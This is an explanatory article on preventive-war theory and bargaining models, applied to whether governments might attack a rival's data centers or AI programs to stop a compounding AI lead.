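# Preventive war and the fear of a rival's compounding AI lead

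## What is a preventive war, and what is a compounding AI lead?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects a later war, against a stronger rival, to go worse. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* (2011) that historians have found this reasoning behind wars across nearly three thousand years. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because of the fear that a rival's AI will soon be able to improve itself, and that once this begins, nobody will ever close the gap between the two countries. A government that believes this asks whether to act now, while acting might still help.

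A similar fear already appears in American politics. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Breitbart that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026). Most of the ten defense and cybersecurity experts Svab consulted found this picture too apocalyptic, and Bessent's remark is not evidence of a plan for war. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, goes much further. He urges the United States to prepare for the possibility of striking Chinese data centers before China reaches human-level AI, in a report that Wilkins covered in September 2026 in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). Stokes himself calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, a caveat that the French site Developpez.com puts at the top of its account, *Un ancien responsable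 de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* (2026).

No state is known to have attacked another to stop its AI progress, so the argument has to draw on theories of why wars start, analogies (mostly with nuclear weapons), war games, and proposals like Stokes's.

### Preventive war, preemptive attack, preventive attack

Levy sums up the logic of preventive war as "better now than later". A government sees a rival rising and expects its own relative power to fall. It fears that this decline will bring weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands from the other side, and perhaps a war in worse conditions. On Levy's account, the issue is power, and any other disputes between the two states are secondary.

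Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is an example of a preventive war. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, and Japanese leaders worried about what Russia could do in East Asia once all three projects were finished.

A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual textbook case is Israel's destruction of much of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, while Egyptian troops stood massed in Sinai. The case for striking first was that Egypt would soon attack, though historians still argue over whether it meant to. In Levy's account, a preemptor does not want a war, but thinks one is coming anyway and wants the advantage of the first blow. A state that starts a preventive war does want war in the short term, because it prefers this war to a worse one later.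 Scott Silverstone describes the motive in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* as fear of the future, of a conflict that may come in two years or in five.

The term "preventive attack" is broader than "preventive war" and covers any armed, covert or cyber attack meant to stop a rival's growth in power, including attacks far short of war. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was a preventive attack, but it did not start a preventive war. Karl Mueller also uses the term broadly when he applies it to AI in his chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The methods he lists include missile strikes, sabotage, hacking and assassination, and the targets include chip factories, power plants and researchers. He describes his own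 definition as loose. Levy's definition is narrower because it counts only military responses and treats covert action as an alternative to preventive war.

The loose definition suits AI because several of the cheaper ways to hurt an AI project don't require an army. But most of the theory explains why states go to war, and a government that would never start a war over a rival's AI might still approve covert sabotage. Evidence about war therefore doesn't necessarily apply to sabotage, or the reverse.

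### What the law permits

International law distinguishes preemption from prevention by whether an attack is imminent. The Charter of the United Nations forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except in self-defence under Article 51 or in military measures that the Security Council authorizes under Chapter VII. Article 51 refers to an armed attack that "occurs", but by long custom a threatened state may strike first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate.

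A United Nations high-level panel described the law this way in 2004 and declined to extend the rule to more distant threats. It said that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive force should take them to the Security Council, which may authorize force even against a distant threat. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there is by definition still time to negotiate, deter or contain. It worried about the precedent a state would set by acting without the Council's approval: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

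Lawyers had to apply the distinction in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In an argument summarized by Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguished three views of self-defence. The permissive view allows force against anticipated future threats, the middle view allows it against imminent attacks, and the strict view requires an attack to have occurred already. He wrote that most international lawyers find the permissive view untenable. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argued that the strikes looked much more like preventive war than self-defence, because he saw no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were still going on. He added that most governments, including the American one, had considered the Osirak raid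 unlawful too.

Governments have been less strict than the lawyers. The United States, Australia, Germany and France all explicitly or implicitly supported Israel's claim of self-defence in 2025 without explaining its legal basis, and Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, has discussed whether preventive force is becoming normal. Gill counters that silence and expressions of "understanding" do not create a new legal rule. He is probably right about the law, but a government weighing an attack will also look at what happened to the last states that launched one.

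Training a powerful AI model is not, on any ordinary reading, a sign of an imminent armed attack, so a state could not justify bombing a rival's data centers as self-defence. The other legal route is authorization by the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, so neither has a realistic lawful way to bomb the other's data centers. The law discourages an attack, but it may not be enough to stop a frightened government.

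### The AI vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The term has no settled definition, and the editors of the RAND collection let each contributor supply one. Mueller's definition requires that the AI be able to improve itself without human help. If AGI is defined this way, the first state to build it has a widening lead almost by definition. Otherwise, whether the lead widens is a factual question, and anyone who claims that it does has to show it.

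Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is how Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the word. (President Trump began in September 2026 to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", as The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) recounts. That is a rebranding, and it makes no claim about how capable the systems are.)

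Systems of either sort need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Much of it sits in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file. The chips, buildings and power lines behind an AI lead stay in place, where a missile can hit them, but a thief could carry the weights out of the country on a few drives, or their owner could send them to a backup site abroad.

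In the extreme case, the fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against all others and to keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026) define the term in almost the same way in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They use "trampling" to describe what foreign governments would fear most, the use of such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

Among nuclear powers, the main obstacle to this is the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Submarines and road-mobile missile launchers are well suited to this because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them before any could fire. A state with far better AI than its rival still risks losing its cities if the rival's submarines survive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear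 dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, but they think the prospect may frighten governments anyway.

### Constant leads and compounding ones

Suppose that country A's best AI is one year ahead of country B's. If the lead stays constant, B will have next year what A has today, and it will go on trailing by a year for as long as the race lasts. That is unpleasant for B, but B can plan around it. If the lead compounds, the distance itself grows: a year becomes two, then four, and B's plans are out of date before it can carry them out. A compounding AI lead, then, is a lead that widens because better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research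 or the growth of its resources. (A lag of one year can also become more dangerous without getting any longer, if progress speeds up for everybody and a year comes to contain more of it.)

One way an AI lead can compound is through AI research. An AI model helps its developers write code, run experiments and check results, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. A country that enters this loop a little earlier than its rival could end up far ahead. Patell and Guest say this effect may occur. The loop would slow down if experiments ran short of compute, and the lead would shrink if the rival copied the results or stole the model weights.

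The other route is economic growth that pays for more compute. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large group of capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could rival a skilled workforce. Whoever owns the chips to run them can turn capital into labor. The extra labor produces extra output, part of which buys more chips and power stations to run more AI workers. This loop depends on manufacturing and construction, so it would probably be slower. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would take more than a few years after AGI arrives to adopt it widely.

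The difference in speed affects how a worried government can respond. If it fears the research loop, it may think it has only months left. If it fears the growth loop, it probably has years, and can try export controls, alliances or a larger AI program of its own before considering an attack. The loops may also reinforce each other, since a richer country can buy more compute for research.

### Four links

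Levy reviews the conditions under which a declining state is most likely to choose preventive war. For AI, they reduce to four steps in the argument from "our rival's lead may compound" to "we should attack", and all four must hold.

1. The rival's AI must produce a large shift in power, that is, a large change in how well each side would do in a war. Levy argues that the temptation grows with the size of the shift, although a smaller one can be enough if it carries the rival across a military threshold such as getting the bomb.

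2. The government must believe that the shift is coming soon and will last. A fast shift leaves little time to find allies or build up arms. A temporary one invites waiting: in the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical factor behind their policy of appeasement. It is the belief that does the work here, even if the technology later disappoints.

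3. There must be no bargain that both sides can trust. The difficulty has a name, the commitment problem: a rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength. It may be quite sincere today, and its rival still has to wonder about the next government, or about the same government with far more power in its hands.

4. An attack must work at a bearable cost. Levy would have the attacker ask how likely the strike is to do real damage, how the victim would answer and how soon it could rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the delay may not be worth the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, so easy that the threat of it could deter bids for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Bismarck took a dimmer view of the whole business, and compared preventive war to "suicide for fear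 of death".

The historical cases, the evidence about AI and the policy proposals that follow each bear on one or more of these links.

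## Which states start wars when the balance of power is shifting?

The argument for attacking a rival begins with a large shift in power that is expected to last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts since Thucydides have treated such shifts as a cause of war, and they worry that advanced AI could revive the fear of being overtaken. Political scientists disagree about which side strikes. Dale Copeland thinks it is usually the state losing ground, while A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler think it is usually the one catching up.

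### Copeland: the declining state attacks

Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the great power most likely to start a major war is one that is militarily dominant but expects to decline. He calls this dynamic differentials theory because it combines the present gap in military strength between great powers (the differential) with the direction in which leaders expect that gap to move. He assumes that leaders are rational, mainly want security, and can't be sure what other states will want in the future. Under these assumptions, a government could start a major war without being greedy or seeking glory.

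The state most likely to start a war is one that can still win today but doubts that it could win later. A dominant state that expects to stay dominant loses nothing by waiting. A weak state that is getting weaker has a motive to fight but poor odds of winning. A rising state has the strongest reason to wait, since every year of growth improves its odds and reduces its likely losses. Copeland adds that this holds even if the rising state wants status and prestige, because it will get more of both by fighting at its peak.

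Copeland thinks that decline makes major war more likely when leaders see it as both deep and inevitable. To judge this, he divides power into military, economic and potential. Potential power is roughly the people, land and resources that a country could later turn into wealth and weapons. A state that leads in arms and has the bigger economy can build more arms if a rival starts to catch up. But a state that leads only in arms will fall far behind once a rival with more people and land industrializes, and no amount of effort at home will prevent it.

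War is the most hard-line of a declining state's possible responses. Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, lists five: accommodate the rival, do nothing, deter it, provoke a crisis, or start a war. Leaders choose whichever they expect to give the state the best chance of survival. Tougher policies may halt the decline, but they also raise the risk of escalating into a war nobody planned.

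Suppose a government believes that if it does nothing, there is a 50% chance that its rival will attack once the rival is stronger, and that the government would have a 50% chance of surviving that war. Its chance of survival if it waits is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of surviving a war today, it attacks. But if it puts the chance of a later attack at only 20%, waiting gives it a 90% chance of survival, and it stays at peace. The military balance is the same in both cases, and the decision changes only because the government has a different opinion of its rival's intentions.

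The number of great powers also affects whether a declining state starts a war. In a multipolar system, one with three or more great powers, an attacker may have to fight a coalition, so Copeland expects a declining state to start a major war only if it is markedly stronger than each of the others. In a bipolar system, with two, it has only one serious opponent, so it may attack when the two are roughly equal, and occasionally even when it is the weaker. Copeland's examples of near-equals that went to war are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. Levy agrees that bipolarity is more dangerous in this respect, because a declining state in a multipolar system has a better chance of finding allies and more reason to worry that a third power will profit if it exhausts itself in a war.

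Copeland finds that declining powers started both World Wars and all seven of the earlier major wars he examines. He also finds that the state that foresaw its own decline started each key crisis of the early Cold War. Such a perfect record is somewhat suspect, because most great powers are declining relative to some other state, and a scholar who looks for fear of decline in a government that went to war will usually find it. A list of wars also leaves out the powers that declined without starting one.

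### Germany in 1914

Copeland's theory relies most heavily on the case of the First World War. Germany had the best army in Europe, and Copeland cites estimates by Kugler and William Domke that its mobilized military power in 1914 nearly equalled that of Britain, Russia and France combined. But Russia had far more people and land, and its army reforms and railway modernization were due to be completed by 1917. Germany therefore led in military power but trailed in potential power, the combination Copeland considers most dangerous.

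According to Levy, Germany's generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but doubted that they could still win a two-front war against Russia and its ally France after 1917. Germany had passed up an easier opportunity for war in 1905, just after Japan had defeated Russia. This counts against the view that Germany simply wanted conquest, and it fits Copeland's point that German leaders held back until they saw their country declining.

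According to the Wikisum notes, he argues that Germany then set out to create a crisis that would start a war with Russia and leave Russia with the blame. Levy, drawing on the historian Fritz Fischer, likewise writes that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. A state that starts a preventive war has good reasons to hide the fact, since it wants support at home and sympathy abroad.

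Historians have argued about July 1914 for a century, and many of them hold several governments responsible. Much of the evidence could mean either that Germany chose war or that it backed its ally in the hope that Russia would give way. Levy also asks why, if Germany had such a strong motive to attack before 1917, Russia confronted it rather than playing for time until its own forces were ready. He suggests that one side may have misjudged the trend, that the two may have looked at different kinds of military strength, or that domestic politics drove the decision. Germany's fear of Russian strength by 1917 was real and probably helped to cause the war, but it is much less clear whether that fear was enough on its own.

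### Organski and Kugler: the challenger attacks

Organski's power transition theory, set out in 1958, challenged the common view that a balance of power keeps the peace. He argued that peace is most secure when one state is clearly dominant. That state builds an international order, meaning rules about trade, territory and alliances, that suits itself and its friends. A country that grows strong later finds the benefits already shared out. It has to accept this while it is weak, but once it approaches parity, or rough equality, with the dominant state, it can fight for better terms.

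War therefore requires a challenger that is both growing and dissatisfied with the existing order. The usual example of a transition between satisfied states is Britain and the United States, which did not fight when the United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century.

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) tested the theory against the record of the major powers. Later scholars usually cite their figures for twenty cases in which two leading states faced each other. No war followed in the four cases where the two were unequal, or in the six where they were about equal but neither was overtaking the other. In the remaining ten, one state was overtaking the other, and five of these ended in war. Overtaking therefore looks necessary for a major war, but it led to one only half the time. With only five wars in the sample, two or three different outcomes would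 have changed the result.

Organski had also expected the challenger to attack as it drew level with the dominant state. Organski and Kugler found instead that Germany had already passed Britain by 1913 and was significantly ahead by 1939, and they acknowledged that this was not what their model predicted. They responded that, counting allies, both World Wars began before Germany's coalition had overtaken Britain's. Woosang Kim later reworked the statistics and found that major wars do occur near equality if the strength of allies is included. Copeland replies that this concedes most of the argument, because if Germany was well ahead of every other single state, then the country that attacked was the strongest one in the system.

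### Where the two theories disagree

| | Copeland | Organski and Kugler |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually attacks? | The dominant state that expects to decline | The rising challenger |
| When? | While it is still ahead, once it sees a deep decline that it can't stop | Around the time it catches up with the dominant state |
| Does satisfaction with the existing order matter? | No, fear about future security is enough | Yes, a satisfied challenger has no reason to fight |
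| Do other great powers matter? | Yes, they restrain an attacker in a multipolar system | Little in the original theory, more once allies count |

Both theories can claim the First World War as support because they compare Germany with different countries. Organski and Kugler treat it as a challenger rising relative to Britain, while Copeland treats it as a dominant state declining relative to Russia. German leaders had reason to fear both rivals. Levy notes that they worried Britain might destroy their growing fleet in port, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. One way to choose between the theories is to ask which rival the German government was worrying about when it went to war. The generals' concern about Russia's strength by 1917 favors Copeland.

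Copeland's logic is also stronger. Organski and Kugler need to explain why a state that will be stronger in five years would fight now. They could answer that the challenger expects its growth to peak, or suspects that the dominant state is about to strike first. But a challenger with either worry has begun to think like a declining state, which supports Copeland's view that fear of decline leads states to start wars.

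The peaceful handover from Britain to the United States is harder for Copeland to explain. Britain was permanently losing its lead to a country with much greater potential power, and it did not respond with force. Copeland could fairly reply that Britain had no marked military superiority over the other great powers and had several of them to worry about. But the ease with which Britain accommodated the Americans suggests that it mattered who was rising and what they seemed to want.

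### What the statistics show

Case studies that mostly cover wars can't show how often fear of decline leads to war, because they leave out most of the cases where peace held. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, wrote that nobody had yet done a general statistical study of the question. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms and estimated whether it made war between pairs of states more probable. He found that the motive was often present when states fought, but that it had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

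If declining governments that stay at peace are just as worried as those that attack, then archival evidence that an attacker's ministers were worried does little to show that worry caused the war.

Levy thinks studies of this kind measure power too crudely. They tend to combine armies, industry and population into one index, while governments fear particular threats. In the mid-1930s, France worried about the German army and Britain about German bombers. An index also moves gradually, while some of the changes that alarm governments come in steps. Levy's examples include the completion of a railway, Czechoslovakia's arms sale to Egypt in 1955, and Iraq's nuclear program. The standard data on national capabilities don't capture any of these properly. A poor measure tends to hide a real effect, so Lemke's result doesn't prove that there is none.

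Preventive war is also hard to study because it depends on what leaders expect, and most data record only what has already happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to solve this by forecasting each state's future power with a statistical model and using the forecasts as a measure of what leaders would have expected. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

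Bell and Johnson's evidence for the preventive motive is better than Lemke's evidence against it, because they measured something closer to the theory. They still didn't measure what governments believed. A forecast computed from decades of data may differ a good deal from what a frightened cabinet thought at the time, and governments often misjudge their rivals.

Schub found in *Unfair Fights* that preventive conflict was more likely when the declining state began with a larger advantage. He explains this using the bargaining theory of war, arguing that a smaller shift is enough to make a deal impossible when the starting position is more lopsided. The finding is more consistent with Copeland's account, in which the attacker is strong, than with one in which war breaks out between equals.

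Dong Sun Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers over the past two centuries. He argues that war depends mainly on whether the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, a plan to win quickly by movement and surprise, or an attrition strategy, a plan to wear the enemy down. A manoeuvre strategy makes it easier for a government to start a war because it can picture a short one. Germany had such a strategy in 1914 with the Schlieffen Plan, as did Japan in 1941 with its plan for Pearl Harbor.

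The evidence on parity itself is mixed. *Gravitating toward War*, a statistical study of conflict between pairs of states, reports that unequal pairs look less prone to fighting, as Organski would expect. But large and powerful countries also fight more, since they have more reach and more interests to quarrel over. Some of the danger between two large powers may therefore come from their size, and that danger would remain even if one pulled ahead.

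### Why most declining states do not attack

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treats the preventive motive as a link between a change in power and the outbreak of a war. The motive's strength depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a future war is, and what chance of victory they see. Governments weigh even a strong motive against their other concerns. In his later article, Levy says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own.

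Instead of starting a preventive war, a declining state can look for allies, buy weapons or try to revive its economy. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 when such alternatives seemed to have run out. After the Czech arms sale to Egypt, Israeli leaders believed that a second round of war with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. Levy thinks that both the belief and the failure to get arms strengthened the case for attacking.

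Domestic politics also favors delay, especially in democracies. A leader who starts a war suffers politically if it goes badly, while a successor faces the consequences of waiting. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought that politicians rarely risk everything for a speculative long-term gain. Scott Silverstone also points to legitimacy. He argues that Britain and France declined to fight when Germany sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936 partly because they feared that even a successful war would divide opinion at home and leave an unstable peace.

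Levy, however, thinks preventive war is more tempting than Brodie allowed, citing psychological research which finds that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. His example is Japan, which in 1941 attacked a country whose economy it could not hope to match, something weaker states rarely do. Copeland argues that Japan attacked because trade restrictions were cutting it off from resources it needed, and its leaders expected it to get weaker every year.

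### Doubts about the evidence

Much of the evidence that states fight preventive wars comes from what leaders said, and an aggressor would rather tell colleagues and posterity that it acted from fear than from greed. Copeland's best answer is to look at timing. If a government passes up good chances to attack while it is rising and then fights soon after it begins to fear decline, its behavior supports what its leaders said. Bell and Johnson don't rely on leaders' statements, but they have to guess at beliefs from data. Neither answer is complete, but the two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement adds some support to the preventive explanation.

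The small number of cases is a harder problem to solve. Great power wars are rare, and Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that the large and rapid economic shifts that should cause them are "exceedingly rare" too. Researchers can enlarge the sample by adding smaller states and smaller shifts, as the statistical studies do, but the theory predicts less about those cases. With so few large and rapid shifts, history also offers little evidence of how governments behave when power moves very fast.

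Many declining states have responded by forming alliances or by retrenching, cutting their commitments to fit their shrinking resources. Copeland's theory can account for these cases because it predicts war only if the decline is deep and milder options won't stop it. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because whenever a declining state stays at peace, a defender can say that its decline must not have looked deep or inevitable enough. A fair test has to establish what leaders expected before it looks at what they did.

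In *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, Fuerst (2010) argues that scholars have overrated the danger of preventive war because they treat the rising state as passive. A rising state knows it might be attacked, so it has strong reason to reassure its rival. In his mathematical model, it can do this by making a public promise that would be politically damaging to break, or by limiting the growth of its power. Sacrifices made as gestures achieve nothing in the model if they leave the future balance of power unchanged.

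West Germany did something like this after 1949, when France feared its recovery. It first joined France in the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the two countries' coal and steel production, and later accepted limits on its rearmament as part of its entry into the Western alliance. France then allowed a limited revival of German military power. Between 1933 and 1938, by contrast, Germany saw that France was unwilling to fight and exploited this to remilitarize the Rhineland and annex the Sudetenland. Fuerst's own explanation for Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is that domestic politics kept Egypt from reassuring Israel.

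## When is attacking now better than bargaining?

France and West Germany found a bargain that both preferred to another war. In principle, any two states should be able to do the same, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. They could agree beforehand on the division a war would probably produce and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats states' failure to do so as the central puzzle about war.

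Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this span of possible deals the bargaining range. If one side is stronger, the range moves in its favor but doesn't disappear, because the costs of war create it.

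A government that expected to gain from attacking might have gained even more from a deal. A good explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to include what stopped them from settling.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to hide or misrepresent them. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, so Russia kept refusing to compromise. The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts.

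### Fear of the peace to come

A government expects a rising rival to demand more later, so it puts little trust in the rival's promises today. This is true even if the two understand each other's strength and aims perfectly and both prefer a permanent division of the benefits to a war.

Fearon's example is the Balkans before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard there that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But nobody could have enforced the promise, and greater strength would have drawn Russia into a more aggressive policy whether or not it wanted conquest.

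In this account the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whereas Copeland's declining state worries about surviving a future attack. Fearon uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, he argues, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the price of oil. A government could similarly fear the leverage a rival would gain from AI, even if it never expected the rival to attack.

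In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that AI could make the commitment problem unusually severe. A state that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and allies, but one with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so only goodwill would hold it to its earlier promises. This argument assumes that such an advantage is possible, which is much disputed. Delaney thinks that a country would more likely than not gain one if it alone built superintelligence, while a reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10%.

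### How large a shift is too large?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a shift in power makes every possible bargain fail. In the model, two states divide one unit of benefits in each period. They value a unit next period at δ units today, where δ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. The whole flow of benefits is therefore worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. M is what a state can expect to get by fighting, after the costs of war.

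1. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least what the rival could get by fighting now, M_declining(today).

2. In the current period it can hand over the whole unit, but no more than that.

3. From the next period on, it could get M_rising(tomorrow) by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise to accept less. The most it can believably leave for its rival is B − M_rising(tomorrow), and today that is worth δ times as much.

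Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ × [B − M_rising(tomorrow)] to the declining state. If M_declining(today) is larger than this, the declining state attacks. One unit now plus the discounted value of everything later makes up the whole flow (1 + δB = B), so the condition for war can be rearranged as:

δ × M_rising(tomorrow) − M_rising(today) > B − M_declining(today) − M_rising(today)

The left side is the rise in the rival's war value. The right side is what peace saves, which is the total minus what the two states could get by fighting. The declining state attacks when the rise is bigger than the saving.

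The condition is simpler if both governments are very patient and war destroys a fixed share of everything at stake. A war that destroys 20% of the value then becomes attractive once the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the value, no shift is large enough, which is why nuclear weapons change the calculation so much.

Powell shows that the same condition can explain preemptive attacks. When striking first is a big advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its enemy, so waiting itself shifts power.

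### A worked example

For illustration only, let δ be 0.9, which makes B equal to 10, and let each side lose 1 by fighting. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning today. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to its rival. Peace saves the remaining 2, which war would destroy.

Many deals would leave both states better off than war. For example, a permanent 60–40 split is worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rising one, so each gains 1 compared with war.

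Suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 0.3 next period and stay there. The rising state could then get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it will no longer accept 4. Even if the rising state gives up everything this period, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6 to the declining state. War is worth 5, so the declining state attacks. In Powell's condition, the rival's discounted war value rises by 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, which is more than the 2 that war would destroy.

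Suppose instead that the same decline takes three periods, at 0.1 per period. The rival's war value then rises by 0.6 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.4 at the third, all well below 2.

| Period | Chance of winning | Value of attacking | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline, period 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Gradual decline, period 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Gradual decline, period 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.1 |
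| Gradual decline, period 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 4.6 |

The figures for peace assume that the rising state gives up the whole unit in every period until the shift is over. Even then, the rising state does better than it would in a war. The declining state ends up equally weak in both cases, but in the gradual case it has time to collect more concessions as it declines, and this is enough to keep the peace.

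The result depends on who sets the terms. In the table, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes them, and the declining state gets no more than it could by fighting. Accepting peace in the first period of the gradual decline is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, less than the 5 from war, so the declining state attacks. Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts. A slow decline is safer than a fast one, but it avoids war only if the declining state can get good terms while it is still strong.

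For AI, the length of a "period", the time two governments need to adjust their terms, matters a great deal. Between great powers, it could easily be a year or more. If a rival's AI moved the balance of power within months, the governments would have little chance to trade concessions during the shift. The same shift spread over a decade would be closer to the gradual case.

### When the rival chooses to grow stronger

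In the example, the shift happens without either country choosing it, as it might when one country's population grows faster than the other's. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make.

The prediction changes if the rising state can gain its extra 30 percentage points only by building a new weapon, and its rival can see the work. If the rising state starts building, the rival attacks, and the rising state ends up with a war worth 3 to it. If it doesn't build, it can get at least 3 without paying for the weapon. So it doesn't build, and there is no war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace always holds when the investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters the investment.

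If the rival might be able to build in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapon and present it as an accomplished fact. The other government knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. Take the same numbers again, and suppose that the two states now split each unit 60–40:

- If the rival isn't building, peace is worth 6.
- If the rival is building and the government waits, it gets 0.6 now and terms worth at most 4 from the next period, or 4.2 in all.
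- If the government attacks, it gets 5 in either case.

A state should attack once it thinks the chance that its rival has a secret program is above 56%. If its loss from war is 0.5 rather than 1, the threshold drops to 28%, so attacking can be rational even when the rival probably has no such program. States that expect to lose less in a war need less evidence to attack, so the most powerful states are the most likely to attack an innocent rival by mistake.

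The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Iraq had or was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro argue that a rational government that can't rule out a weapons program and expects to win easily can start a preventive war that turns out to be a mistake. They reject the common view that misperception and other irrational behavior caused the Iraq war.

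That explains how such a war is possible, but it doesn't show whether the American government reasoned well in 2003. A model in which a 28% suspicion can justify an attack will fit many mistaken wars, including some that careless or dishonest governments started. To show that the invasion was a rational gamble, one would also have to show that the government's suspicions were reasonable given the evidence it had.

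A threat also might not deter AI development as it deters a weapons program in the model. A government can give up a bomb and lose little else, but a state that gave up AI research would lose far more than a possible military advantage, because the research could also bring commercial and scientific gains. An AI lead therefore looks partly like a military investment and partly like ordinary economic growth, which a rival can't expect anyone to stop.

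### How close is the rival?

A government that suspects a program must also decide when to attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that imperfectly observes a rival's nuclear efforts and progress over time. If the two can't agree on a deal to stop the program, the state attacks only once the weapon seems imminent. Waiting makes sense because war is costly and a program still far from success hasn't yet shifted any power.

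In Bas and Coe's model, chance determines both when a rival's weapons program makes progress and when the state watching it finds out. If that state finds out too late, the rival gets its weapon by surprise. A false alarm may cause a crisis or a mistaken war. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits their model, contrary to the findings of earlier studies.

In the model, there is no war once the rival has the weapon. Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that the other state will then offer new terms that reflect the rival's strength, and the rival will accept them. The danger of war is greatest just before the weapon is ready. Efforts to reduce the danger can also backfire. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists better intelligence, missile defense and sabotage among the measures that may have counterintuitive effects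 in the model. The same policy may discourage one country from seeking the bomb and encourage another to seek it.

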